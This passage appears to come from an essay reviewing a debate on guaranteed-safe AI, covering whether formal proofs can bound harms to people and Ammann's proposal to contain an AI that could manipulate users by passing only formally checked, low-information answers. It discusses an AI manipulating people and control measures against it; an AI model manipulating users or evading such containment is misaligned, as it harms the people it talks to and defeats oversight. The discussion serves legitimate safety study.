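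Dickson argues that all the most serious threats from AI involve people, so a strong guarantee would require precise models of human bodies and minds. He thinks engineers would have to simulate a whole body of about 36 trillion cells for years to predict what a new virus does. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

Ammann replies that a guarantee needs much less than a prediction. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If none of them could let the virus in, it would be harmless. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, so here too caution would mean losing some benefits. Dickson points out a danger it wouldn't cover, which is that someone could insert a harmful sequence directly into a person's cells. Still, the example shows that setting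 limits on what can happen in a body can be easier than simulating it.

Dickson asks how anyone could prove that a chatbot's answer won't misinform people, when a recipient might post it online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger. Even a true statement can mislead out of context. No cautious range of human reactions solves this, because a model that allows every possible reaction gives no way to distinguish good advice from bad. One commenter asked Ammann how to build a cautious model of human psychology, or a specification that stops an AI from exploiting it.

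Her essay doesn't offer such a model. She writes that guaranteed-safe AI is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because language is too open for a formal definition of safety. That is a reasonable limit for an engineering method, but by accepting it she concedes Dickson's point about people. Steve Omohundro, replying to critics in the same discussion, claimed that an AI accepting only formal problems can solve anything people want solved just as well. Teaching is a counterexample unless someone can formally specify what it means for a pupil to understand.

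Ammann nevertheless intends the approach for AI that could manipulate anyone who talks to it. She proposes containing the AI so that people receive only answers that have passed a formal check. If a proof also shows that a task has just one correct answer, the AI can only give that answer or refuse, so its response conveys at most one bit of information.

Few practical tasks have a single correct answer, so Ammann would accept a limit on how much information the AI's choice can carry. Choosing among 1,000 acceptable grid plans conveys about ten bits, which leaves very little room for persuasion. An AI tutor or negotiator can't work under such a limit, because its job is to choose what to say to someone.
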